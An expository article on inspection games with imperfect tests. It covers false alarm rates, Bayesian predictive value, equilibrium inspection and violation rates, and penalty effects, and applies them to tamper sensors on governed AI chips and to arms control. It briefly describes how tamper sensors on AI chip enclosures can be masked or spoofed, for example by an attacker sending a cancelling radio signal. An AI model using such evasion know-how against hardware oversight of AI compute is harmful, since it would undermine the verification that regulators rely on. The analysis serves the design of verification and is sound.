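# Inspection games with false alarms, and how deterrence changes what a tamper alarm means for governed AI chips

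## False alarms, base rates and inspectees who choose

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee keeps to a rule that the inspectee might gain by breaking. Game theorists first built such models for arms control in the 1960s and have since applied them to tax audits, pollution control and ticket checks on trains. Most real checks miss some violations and wrongly flag some people who complied. Doctors and engineers face the same two kinds of error and have standard ways to trade one off against the other. An inspector has the added difficulty that the inspectee knows about the check and takes it into account when deciding whether to break the rule.

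A governed chip is an AI chip with hardware or firmware that lets an outside party verify or limit its location or use. In the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the chip sits in a sealed enclosure that wipes its secret keys if a sensor registers tampering. False alarms are a problem because an innocent fault may produce the same reading as tampering. On-site inspectors might be able to determine which occurred, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that there are limits to how thorough they can be.

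### A needle and a fan

Experiments on ordinary computers show how ambiguous such a reading can be. The system first records a radio signal sent between two antennas inside a closed, intact computer case. Anything that later changes the inside of the case also changes the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, had a robot push a needle 0.3 mm thick through the lid of a desktop computer at 250 positions. They set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation measured without the needle. With the computer's fan off, the system gave no false alarms and missed 24% of the insertions.

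The researchers then switched on the fan. Its moving blades also disturb radio waves, and 83% of the readings from the untouched computer exceeded the threshold. They could raise the threshold until the fan no longer set off the alarm, but then the system missed 77% of the needle insertions. A reading between the two thresholds could come from either the fan or a needle.

Fans are only one innocent cause of changes in the readings. In an earlier ten-day trial on a running server, described in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) found that the readings rose and fell with the processor's workload. They also explain that if a device destroys its own secrets in response to an alarm, a threshold that is too low will cause needless shutdowns or leave the owner with a permanently dead machine.

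### Two errors and a threshold

A false alarm is an alarm about an inspectee who complied, and its probability is α. The probability of missing a violation is β, so the detection probability is 1−β. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors.

Suppose that readings from intact devices scatter around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that readings from tampered devices scatter around 3 with the same spread. The inspector raises an alarm whenever a reading exceeds some threshold. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false alarm probability α of 5%, the share of the intact curve above the threshold, and a detection probability of 91%, the share of the tampered curve above it. Raising the threshold to 2.33 reduces the false alarm probability to 1%, but it also reduces the detection probability to 75%.

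The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection probability against the false alarm probability for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the inspector never raises an alarm to the corner where the inspector always does. Random guessing would give a diagonal line between those corners. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) draw the curve for a much poorer instrument, whose two bell curves are only one standard deviation apart. Holding its false alarm probability to 5% gives a detection probability of about 26%. They also note that an inspector who wants no false alarms must never raise an alarm, and so will never detect anything. The radio experiment had no false alarms because the researchers set the threshold at the highest untampered reading, but the next untampered reading could still exceed it.

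Changing the threshold moves the inspector along the curve. Lifting the whole curve takes a better measurement, which Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also achieved. They added a panel of switchable radio reflectors to the case and, with the fan running, tuned it to cancel the fan's effect. Using a threshold chosen while the fan was off, they then measured 2.4% false alarms and 20% misses on the running computer.

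The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a single reading favors violation over compliance. It is the height of the violation curve at that reading divided by the height of the compliance curve. In the example with centers at 0 and 3, a reading of 1.5 has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. A reading of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely under tampering as under compliance, and a reading of 3 is about 90 times as likely. The ratio at the threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so it gives the increase in detection probability per unit increase in false alarm probability when the inspector lowers the threshold slightly.

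Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that, for a given α, the test that misses the fewest violations raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. If readings with and without tampering follow equally wide bell curves, this is equivalent to setting a threshold on the reading. In other cases the two tests can differ. Avenhaus and Krieger show that if tampering makes readings more erratic as well as higher, the best test also raises an alarm at unusually low readings.

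An alarm can be treated as a reading with a likelihood ratio of (1−β)/α. In the radio experiment with the fan on and the threshold unadjusted, that ratio was 93/83, or about 1.1, so the alarm carried almost no information. With the tuned panel, the ratio was about 33.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a ratio of 33 does not say how likely it is that somebody tampered. For that, one also needs the violation rate q, the share of inspectees who violate, which statisticians call the base rate. Of all inspections, a share q(1−β) involve a violation and an alarm, and a share (1−q)α involve compliance and an alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, divides the true alarms by all the alarms:

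predictive value = q(1−β) / [q(1−β) + (1−q)α]

The odds of a violation after an alarm equal the odds before it, q/(1−q), multiplied by (1−β)/α.

Every row below assumes 10,000 sealed devices and a test that detects 90% of tampering and gives false alarms on 5% of intact devices. Only the assumed violation rate changes.

| Violation rate | Tampered devices | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
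|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The number of alarms is a poor guide to the number of violations. Between the second row and the third, tampering falls by 90% but alarms fall by only 13%.

### Who sets the violation rate

A doctor can treat the base rate as fixed, because the share of patients who have a tumor does not depend on how good the scanner is. The violation rate an inspector faces can change with the test, because it results from decisions by people who know that the test exists and roughly how well it works.

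Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) describe the contrast in terms of hypothesis testing in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*. Their inspector checks a plant for illegal pollution and must decide whether the manager acted legally. In a textbook problem the two hypotheses would be "states of nature", but here they are "strategic choices" of the manager, so Rothenstein and Zamir use game theory. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) stress in *Inspection games* that an inspectee who wants to hide a violation can also manipulate the data. This means that β, too, partly depends on what the violator does. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated such manipulation for the radio sensor, with an attacker who has studied a copy of the computer and transmits a signal that cancels the needle's effect.

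This changes how to read the table. Suppose one owner in ten would tamper if nobody checked, and a 90% chance of detection cuts this to one in a thousand. The test has then prevented 99% of the tampering, and 98% of its alarms are false. The alarms would look the same if hardly any owner had ever wanted to tamper, but then the test would have prevented almost nothing and still flagged about 500 innocent owners. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing what the owners would have done without the test, which the predictive value does not show.

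Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a similar problem in drug approval. A regulator announces how strong the statistical evidence for a new drug must be, and companies privately know how good their drugs are. A company enters only if approval is likely enough to repay the cost of trials. Hossain and colleagues prove that a laxer standard draws in weaker drugs, so the regulator's choice of threshold changes the mix of drugs it has to judge as well as its chance of error on each one. Unlike an inspectee, who can choose to comply, a company cannot choose whether its drug works.

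### Equilibrium on the Munich trains

When the inspector's best policy depends on what the inspectee does, and vice versa, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked nobody, nobody would pay. Neither extreme is an equilibrium, so both sides must randomize, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

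Suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine is 60 and each check costs 2. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check times 60 equals 3, so inspectors check one passenger in 20. The transport company is indifferent between checking and not checking when the chance of catching a dodger times 60 equals 2, so one passenger in 30 dodges. Because the fare does not appear in the second calculation, doubling it makes inspectors check twice as often in equilibrium, but the share of dodgers does not change. The violation rate depends on the inspector's costs and the size of the fine.

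Avenhaus reports that the actual frequency of checks in Munich was close to what the model predicted. But the fines covered only half the cost of the checks, when in equilibrium they should have covered all of it. He guesses that habitual dodgers recognize the inspectors and slip away, which would make the checks less random than the model assumes.

### From test bans to false alarms

Ticket inspectors rarely mistake a valid ticket for an invalid one, and the early arms control models also left out false alarms. The US arms control agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s, when governments were negotiating a nuclear test ban. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) studied how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections across events that might be secret tests, such as seismic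 tremors. In Dresher's game, an inspection that coincides with a violation always exposes it. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), Michael Maschler's 1966 version dropped the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain and introduced inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to a strategy before the inspectee moves.

Inspection games began to include measurement error when they were applied to nuclear safeguards. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates this phase from 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty created a need to account for nuclear material. Weighing and sampling are never exact, so some honest plants will seem to have lost material. Medical and biological researchers commonly fix the false alarm probability by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that this is not enough for safeguards, because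 a false accusation has serious consequences for the state and the inspectorate, which a model has to include explicitly. Avenhaus and Canty brought much of this work together in their 1996 book *Compliance Quantified*.

Economists now cite that book in work on AI. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival powers, each of which could advance in secret. In its illustrative example, both powers can afford enough monitoring to deter secret advances for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months.

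### The payoffs when the test can err

Avenhaus's model of treaty verification needs six symbols, three for each party. Compliance without an alarm counts as zero for both.

| Outcome | Inspector | Inspectee |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | −e | −f |
| Detected violation | −a | −b |
| Undetected violation | −c | +d |

All six numbers are positive, with e < a < c and f < b. Under the first ordering, a detected violation is worse for the inspector than a false alarm, because the treaty exists to prevent violations and catching one means prevention failed. The model omits the cost of carrying out the inspection.

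Now the inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the inspectee chooses whether to comply. Each cell lists the inspector's expected payoff first, then the inspectee's.

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −eα, −fα | −a(1−β) − cβ, −b(1−β) + dβ |
| Do not inspect | 0, 0 | −c, d |

If false alarms never happen, α is zero and the top left cell becomes 0, 0. An inspector facing a compliant inspectee then loses nothing by inspecting. Inspection and compliance form an equilibrium as long as violation under inspection has a negative expected payoff, which is true when β is below b/(b+d). If the inspectee gains four times as much from an undetected violation as it loses from a detected one, the inspection must catch more than 80% of violations.

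A positive α makes compliance less attractive, because a compliant inspectee now risks a false accusation. For an inspected inspectee to prefer compliance, the expected penalty b(1−β) has to exceed the expected gain dβ plus the expected loss fα from a false alarm. A positive α also breaks the equilibrium even when the penalty is heavy enough. If the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector does better not to inspect, which avoids false alarms. But without inspection, the inspectee does better to violate. That makes inspection worthwhile again, and inspection makes compliance worthwhile, so no cell of the table is stable. Unless the inspector can commit in advance to inspecting, the inspectee violates some of the time, even though it would expect to lose by violating whenever it was inspected.

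## Treaty verification with a fixed false alarm rate

Avenhaus solves this game for an inspector and an inspectee who each choose without seeing the other's choice. The test's error probabilities, α and β, are fixed, so the unknowns are how often the inspector inspects and how often the inspectee violates. The game is different if the inspector can choose α and announce it.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the solution. The inspector loses 1 from a false alarm (e), 2 from a detected violation (a) and 21 from an undetected one (c). The inspectee loses 1 from a false alarm (f) and 9 from a detected violation (b), and gains 1 from an undetected one (d). The test gives false alarms on 5% of compliant inspectees and detects 90% of violations.

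With these numbers, constant inspection would deter violations, because the inspectee would lose 8 on average by violating and only 0.05 by complying. But an inspector who was sure of compliance would lose 0.05 on each inspection and would stop inspecting, so in the only equilibrium, both sides randomize.

### How often the inspector inspects

Let p be the probability of an inspection. A compliant inspectee loses f only if an inspection takes place and gives a false alarm, so its expected payoff is −pfα. A violator gains d unless an inspection catches it, in which case it forgoes d and also loses b. Its expected payoff is d − p(b+d)(1−β). The inspectee is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, and solving for p gives

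p* = d / [(b+d)(1−β) − fα]

In the example this is 1/(10 × 0.9 − 0.05), or 11.2%. The inspector checks about one time in nine.

The term fα is the expected loss from a false alarm. The larger it is, the more inspections it takes to deter violation. The effect is tiny here, since p* would be 11.1% without false alarms, but it grows when false accusations are more harmful or more frequent. If the formula gives a value above 1, the inspectee does better by violating even under constant inspection, so the inspectee always violates and the inspector always inspects.

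Apart from α and β, every quantity in the formula is one of the inspectee's payoffs. If the inspectee stood to gain 3 rather than 1 from an undetected violation, the inspector would have to inspect 28% of the time. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications these payoffs can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. They recall a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For a single state, they argue, setting a required detection probability amounts to assuming something about that state's gains and losses. This doesn't work for several states with different incentives, but some of the agency's administrators tried it anyway. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

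### How often the inspectee violates

The violation rate q has to leave the inspector indifferent in turn. Inspecting a compliant inspectee costs the inspector eα on average. Inspecting a violator saves c−a whenever the test catches the violation, which is worth (c−a)(1−β) on average. The inspector is indifferent when (1−q)eα = q(c−a)(1−β), or

q/(1−q) = eα / [(c−a)(1−β)]

With e = 1 and c−a = 19, the odds of a violation are 0.05/17.1, so the violation rate is about 0.29%. The inspector would inspect every time if violations were more common than that, and never if they were rarer.

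Like the fare in the Munich example, the inspectee's gains and losses do not appear in this equation. The violation rate depends only on the quality of the test and how the inspector weighs false alarms against missed violations.

A government presumably does not decide at random whether to violate a treaty, so a violation probability of 0.29% needs another interpretation. The game theorist John Harsanyi proposed that each player has private reasons that shift its payoffs slightly. The player acts on these reasons deliberately, but its opponent can only assign probabilities to what it will do. On this reading, q describes the inspector's uncertainty. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) instead models a large population in which q is the share of people who violate, and people switch between violating and complying when they notice that others are doing better.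 Nobody has to randomize or even know the payoffs. This second reading fits tax returns or train tickets far better than a treaty with a few dozen parties.

### Better tests, equally doubtful alarms

The violation rate also determines how far the inspector can trust an alarm. Avenhaus does not take this step, but it follows from his model. Multiplying the equilibrium odds by (1−β)/α, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the odds of a violation after an alarm:

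eα / [(c−a)(1−β)] × (1−β)/α = e/(c−a)

Both error probabilities cancel, so that

predictive value = e / (e + c − a)

With e = 1 and c−a = 19, 5% of alarms are true, however good the test is. The table compares four tests, two of which have the error rates of the radio tamper sensor in the needle experiments. The last column gives the predictive value each test would have if the violation rate stayed at 0.29%.

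| Test | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Equilibrium violation rate | Equilibrium predictive value | Predictive value if 0.29% violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 90% | 0.29% | 5% | 5% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1% | 90% | 0.06% | 5% | 21% |
| Radio sensor, fan on, tuned panel | 2.4% | 80% | 0.16% | 5% | 9% |
| Radio sensor, fan on, unadjusted | 83% | 93% | 4.5% | 5% | 0.3% |

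If an inspector replaced the first test with the second and inspectees did not react, 21% of alarms would be true. That is well above the one in 20 at which inspecting becomes worthwhile, so the inspector inspects more often. Violating is then no longer worthwhile, and inspectees do it less. The violation rate settles where one alarm in 20 is again true. In 10,000 inspections, the first test produces about 525 alarms, of which 26 are true, and the second about 105, of which 5 are true.

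The new test cuts violations by four fifths, but someone who looked only at the share of alarms that were true would conclude that it was no better than the old one. That share reflects the inspector's priorities: this inspector will accept 19 false alarms to catch one violation, so it keeps inspecting until there are 19 false alarms for every true one. If a false alarm lowered its payoff by 2 instead of 1, the inspector would be more reluctant to inspect, so the violation rate would double to 0.58% and the share of alarms that were true would rise to 9.5%.

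The result depends on the model's assumption that inspecting causes no losses except those from false alarms. Suppose each inspection also takes staff time that the inspector values at 0.1. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if violations are more common, and the error probabilities no longer cancel. With the first test, 0.87% of inspectees violate and 14% of alarms are true; with the second, the figures are 0.64% and 37%. A better test makes alarms more trustworthy when inspections are expensive and false alarms do little harm. The predictive value is approximately constant only when the losses from false alarms far outweigh the cost of the inspection itself.

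### A parallel in doping tests

Kirstein (2009), in *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring*, reaches a similar result in a different way. In his model, the enforcer receives a free but fallible test result for every athlete and then decides whether to punish. It gains G from punishing a doper and loses L from punishing a clean athlete. The enforcer cannot commit in advance to acting on the result.

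Full compliance is impossible here too. If the enforcer is sure that nobody dopes, it has to treat every positive result as an error and let the athlete off, and athletes who expect this will dope. In what Kirstein calls the lenient equilibrium, the enforcer never punishes after a negative result and punishes only some of the athletes who test positive. It must be indifferent about punishing them, which requires the share of positives that are true to equal L/(L+G). This share again doesn't depend on the test's accuracy. If G and L are equal and the test catches 90% of dopers, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% lowers doping from 5.3% to 1.1%, but half of all positives still come from clean athletes.

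The inspector in Avenhaus's game randomizes whether to look, and Kirstein's enforcer randomizes whether to act on what it sees. Both stop responding when too few of their alarms are true, which keeps the predictive value of an alarm from falling below a minimum.

Kirstein's game has two further equilibria. In the "tyrannic" one, all athletes dope and the enforcer punishes everyone, whatever the test result. In the "draconian" one, the enforcer punishes every athlete who tests positive and some who test negative. It is then indifferent between punishing and acquitting athletes who test negative, so the reliability of a negative result stays constant, and a more accurate test makes doping more common. Kirstein concludes that even very small error probabilities may reduce compliance sharply. That is true only if the players reach one of these two equilibria, because in the lenient one compliance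 approaches 100% as the errors vanish. The later journal version, *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement* (Kirstein 2014), therefore recommends legal rules that exclude the tyrannic and draconian equilibria.

### Heavier penalties and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The inspectee's penalty b appears in the formula for the inspection probability but not in the one for the violation rate. Doubling b from 9 to 18 lowers the inspection probability from 11.2% to 5.9% and leaves the violation rate at 0.29%. True and false alarms both become about half as frequent, so the share of alarms that are true stays at 5%. The inspectee is better off under the heavier penalty because it faces about half as many inspections, and therefore about half as many false accusations.

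Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this point about crime in general. He argued that changing the size of a penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. He was criticizing the economic analysis of crime that Gary Becker began in 1968. In Becker's approach, a potential offender takes the chance of punishment as given and weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by that chance. A government can then save money by raising fines and cutting patrols without weakening deterrence.

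Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a probability, because the weather does not respond to the decision. But a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who try to anticipate what drivers will do. Tsebelis argues that treating the police's choice like the weather leads to wrong conclusions, and he finds the same mistake in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organizations.

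The same criticism applies to an inspector who expects the better test in the table to raise the predictive value from 5% to 21%. That expectation treats the violation rate as fixed, like the chance of rain. It may be right for a short while, because the violation rate takes time to change. Doubling the penalty has a similar temporary effect. Until the inspector reacts, inspections continue at the old rate, so violating is no longer worthwhile and inspectees comply. Violation becomes attractive again only after the inspector notices that nearly all its alarms are false and inspects less.

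### When penalties do matter

Tsebelis's result drew a series of objections. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) judged that his general criticism of decision theory withstood them, but that his claim about payoffs holds only in some cases.

One condition is that the inspector has no stake in the penalty. In the game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fines, so it gains more from catching a violator when fines are higher. Suppose an undetected violation gains the violator 1 and costs the inspector 1, an inspection costs 0.1, and inspections catch 90% of violations. In their equilibrium, doubling the fine from 9 to 18 reduces the violation rate from 1.1% to 0.6%. The Munich transport company also keeps its fines, so it has the same incentive. An arms control inspectorate does not collect sanctions, but it might still care about them. If heavy sanctions force a state to undo its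 violation, a detected violation hurts the inspector less, so a falls and the violation rate falls with it.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named Tsebelis's result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and criticized it on two grounds. The first is that governments often move before the other player. Suppose the inspector in the example could bind itself to inspecting 12% of the time, slightly more than p*. The inspectee would then comply, every alarm would be false, and the inspector's expected loss would fall from 0.061 to 0.006. The penalty would matter, because if b were 5 instead of 9, inspections at that rate would no longer deter the inspectee. But an inspector who sees only false alarms is always tempted to skip inspections, so this objection depends on the inspector's ability to keep its commitment.

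Their second ground is that, even without commitment, the proposition holds only if choices are all-or-nothing and changes in payoffs are small. Drivers choose how fast to go, and police choose how much to patrol. Suppose a driver who exceeds the limit by s gains s − s²/2 and expects to pay Fps in fines, where F is the size of the fine and p is the intensity of patrols. The driver's best choice is s = 1 − pF. If the police gain ps from patrolling at a cost of p²/2, they choose p = s. With F = 1, s and p are both 1/2 in equilibrium. Doubling the fine lowers both to 1/3, so a heavier penalty reduces speeding as well as enforcement.

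Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties leave the offenders' behavior unchanged. According to Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, Tsebelis attributed his critics' result to their non-linear payoffs. The squared terms in the driving example do produce that result, because without them drivers would have no reason to prefer a moderate speed and would again choose between extremes. Which model is better depends on whether the offense comes in degrees, as speeding does. A seal on a container of nuclear material is either broken or intact, although a state can choose how much material to take.

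A large change in the penalty can matter even when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the test in the treaty game catches only half of all violations and the other numbers stay the same. With a penalty below 1.1, the inspectee does better by violating even under constant inspection, so it always violates. Just above 1.1, the violation rate drops to about 0.5%, and raising the penalty further doesn't change it. Tsebelis's result therefore applies to penalties that are already heavy enough to deter an inspectee who expects an inspection.

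Franckx models inspections with several levels of violation. Firms choose how much to spend on compliance, and an agency decides how often to inspect but cannot commit to a rate in advance. Suppose that full compliance costs a firm 10, half-measures cost 4 and doing nothing costs nothing. An inspection costs the agency 3. Uncovering half-measures is worth 2 to the agency, and uncovering a firm that has done nothing is worth 6. The fine for doing nothing is 20.

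| Fine for half-measures | Inspection probability | Full compliance | Half-measures | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 11 | 44% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 14 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first increase in the fine changes only the inspection probability, as Tsebelis would expect. The second makes half-measures unattractive, so firms divide between the two extremes. Both sides of the dispute are right about part of the table, since penalties determine which options firms choose between and the agency's payoffs determine how firms divide between them. Raising the fine from 11 to 14 also doubles the share of firms that do nothing, which a legislator would probably not intend when punishing half-measures more severely.

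Manfred Holler questioned whether players would use the equilibrium strategies at all. As Kirstein recounts, Holler proposed that they use maximin strategies instead, in which each player picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the treaty game the inspector would then always inspect, since its worst expected loss is 3.9 if it inspects and 21 if it does not. The inspectee would always comply, since its worst expected loss is 0.05 if it complies and 8 if it violates. Holler argued that these strategies leave the players better off, but here only the inspector gains, with its expected loss falling from 0.061 to 0.05. The inspectee's rises from 0.006 to 0.05 because it faces nine times as many inspections. Donald Wittman objected that maximin strategies are unstable because they are not a Nash equilibrium. That is a problem here, since an inspector who knew that the inspectee was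 following Holler's advice would stop inspecting.

All of these arguments concern a game played once. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) instead considers a single long-term inspector who faces a population of would-be criminals with short horizons and limited rationality. Inspections today can affect the number of violations tomorrow, so the inspector's task becomes one of optimal control, or steering a process over time.

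Suppose each inspection in the treaty game also brings the inspector a benefit of 0.005 by discouraging later violations. The inspector will then keep inspecting when violations are rarer. With the original test, the share of alarms that are true falls from 5% to 4.5%. With the test that gives false alarms only 1% of the time, the share falls to 2.6%, because the future benefit offsets half of the expected loss from false alarms. A better test can therefore make the average alarm less likely to be true when the inspector takes deterrence into account.

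## Nuclear treaty verification when the inspector announces its false alarm rate

The inspector in the previous section had a test with fixed error rates and decided only whether to use it. Most inspectors can also decide how strong the evidence must be before they raise an alarm. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) uses the example of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Seismometers give only a rough estimate of an explosion's size, so each side has to choose how large an estimate must be before it accuses the other.

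Suppose now that the inspector examines every case and chooses α, which also determines β through the ROC curve. The inspector can keep α secret or announce it before the inspectee decides whether to violate.

### The false alarm rate that deters

As in the previous section, an inspected inspectee expects −fα from compliance and d − (b+d)(1−β) from violation. Compliance is at least as good when

1−β(α) ≥ (d + fα) / (b + d)

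where β(α) is the non-detection probability that goes with α. The inspectee is indifferent when the two sides are equal, and the false alarm probability at which this happens is α0.

In the bell curves from the first section, readings center on 0 under compliance and on 3 under violation. If the inspectee would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from a detected one (b = d), and f is small enough to ignore, the inspector needs a detection probability of 50%. A threshold of 3 provides this because half of violators' readings lie above the center of their curve. Only 0.135% of compliant inspectees' readings exceed 3, so α0 is 0.00135.

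The test in the example deters this inspectee even though it misses half of all violations. It would rate as "low" on a scale that US intelligence agencies used in 1979, which O'Neill (1991) describes in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. On that scale, a detection probability of 90% or more counted as "high confidence" and one between 10% and 50% as "low". O'Neill objects that the scale ignores false alarms, since any system can detect every violation if its user always makes an accusation.

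Too many false alarms can also destroy deterrence. In Avenhaus's model, where f < b, every rate above α0 deters. Weissenberger instead assumes that a false accusation hurts more than a justified one (f > b), because a state that has violated keeps some of the benefit even after being challenged. If f were 1.5 times b in the example, compliance would stop being worthwhile once α exceeded about two thirds, because the state would probably be accused whether or not it violated.

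An inspectorate that takes many measurements needs to apply α0 to all of them together. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) considers an inspectee that can divert nuclear material in several small portions. It shows that if the timing of detection does not matter, the inspector should first fix the probability of any false alarm over the whole period, then choose the test that works best against the hardest-to-detect diversion pattern. Twelve independent monthly checks with a false alarm probability of 1% each would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Keeping the yearly probability at 0.135% would require a false alarm probability of about 0.011% per check.

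### When the inspectee does not know the threshold

If the inspector makes no announcement, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. As with the fixed test, neither certain compliance nor certain violation is stable as long as f < b, so in equilibrium the inspectee violates some of the time. It does so only if it is indifferent between violating and complying, so the inspector must be using α0.

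The violation rate q has to make α0 the inspector's best choice. Lowering the threshold slightly produces some additional false alarms, which cost e each, and some additional detections, which save c−a each. The number of additional detections per additional false alarm is the likelihood ratio L at the threshold, so the gains and losses balance when

q/(1−q) × L = e/(c−a)

The left side is the odds of a violation after a reading exactly at the threshold. The odds of a violation after the weakest reading that triggers an alarm are therefore e/(c−a), the same as after any alarm when the test was fixed.

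With e = 1 and c−a = 19, an alarm at the threshold has a 5% chance of being true. A reading of 3, the threshold, has a likelihood ratio of about 90, so the odds of a violation before any reading must be about 1 in 1,700. Most readings that trigger an alarm are some way above the threshold, so the average alarm is more reliable than one at the threshold. The likelihood ratio for all alarms together is 0.5/0.00135, or about 370, which gives a predictive value of 18%.

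An inspector who knows the reading itself can judge the chance of a violation much better than this average allows. At the same violation rate, the probability of a violation is 51% after a reading of 4 and over 95% after a reading of 5. O'Neill complains that specialists talk of "detecting" violations as if evidence came only as yes or no. Here, a report that said only "alarm" would not distinguish a 5% chance of a violation from near certainty.

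The table shows what happens when the inspectee's potential gain rises or falls while the inspector's losses and the two bell curves stay the same.

| Gain from an undetected violation | Detection probability needed | α0 | Violation rate without an announcement | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the penalty | 33% | 0.03% | 0.016% | 15% |
| Equal to the penalty | 50% | 0.135% | 0.058% | 18% |
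| 3 times the penalty | 75% | 1.0% | 0.44% | 25% |
| 9 times the penalty | 90% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 36% |

With a fixed test, the inspectee's payoffs affected only how often the inspector inspected, but here they also affect how often the inspectee violates. Doubling the penalty moves the inspectee from the second row to the first and cuts violations by almost three quarters. A lower detection probability is now enough to deter violations, so the inspector acts only on readings above 3.43, which are at least 328 times as likely under violation as under compliance. Evidence that strong is worth acting on even when violations are very rare. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection to Tsebelis, that penalties matter when choices come in degrees, therefore applies to treaty inspectors who can adjust a threshold.

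Weissenberger points out that inspecting every time with a suitable threshold is also always better than inspecting at random with a fixed one, if false alarms are the only drawback of inspecting. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour had modeled an inspector who consults a fixed detector only some of the time. In the example, an inspector with a threshold of 1.64 could reach a 50% detection probability by checking 55% of cases. Its overall false alarm probability would be 2.7%, about 20 times as high as when inspecting every time with a threshold of 3.

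### Better systems and ambiguous evidence

O'Neill wrote his paper in response to Reagan administration officials, who wanted arms control agreements to leave as little ambiguity as possible about whether the other side was complying. He argued that a better verification system can leave the inspecting government less sure whether the other side has cheated when it finds suspicious evidence. The evidence is stronger, but the better system also makes the other side less likely to cheat in the first place.

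O'Neill compares two indicators that can each read only "guilty" or "innocent". In his model, the inspectee gains between 0 and 1 from cheating successfully. The inspectee knows the exact amount, but the inspector considers all values equally likely. A false accusation hurts the inspector exactly as much as a justified one helps.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if the inspectee cheats | 30% | 76% |
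| "Guilty" reading if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Equilibrium probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator raises fewer false alarms, misses fewer violations, and reduces cheating by more than three quarters. But after a "guilty" reading, the inspector can do no better than a coin toss at judging whether the state cheated.

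The condition on the weakest alarm explains why 50% appears in both columns. Since e equals c−a in this example, the inspector is undecided about accusing when the probability of cheating is 50%. With the original indicator, cheating is so common that the inspector accuses after every "guilty" reading and is undecided after an "innocent" one. The improved indicator deters so much cheating that the inspector never accuses after an "innocent" reading and is undecided after a "guilty" one, accusing 62% of the time. O'Neill calls this indecision "ambivalence" and considers it an unavoidable part of effective verification.

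A better test can even lead to more cheating. In O'Neill's second example, a false accusation harms the inspector a tenth as much as a justified one helps. The improved indicator reads "guilty" for 46% of cheaters instead of 44%, and for 10% of compliant inspectees instead of 20%. Cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. With either indicator, the inspector accuses after every "guilty" reading and is undecided after an "innocent" one. An "innocent" reading from the improved indicator is stronger evidence of compliance, so cheating has to be more common before the inspector will act against it. According to O'Neill, both sides still prefer the improved indicator, because false accusations fall by more than half and the inspector catches almost the same share of cheaters.

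*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) describes a related paradox in which countries use verification technology less often as it improves. The same is true in the treaty game with a fixed test. If the test caught 99% of violations instead of 90%, the inspection probability would fall from 11.2% to 10.2%.

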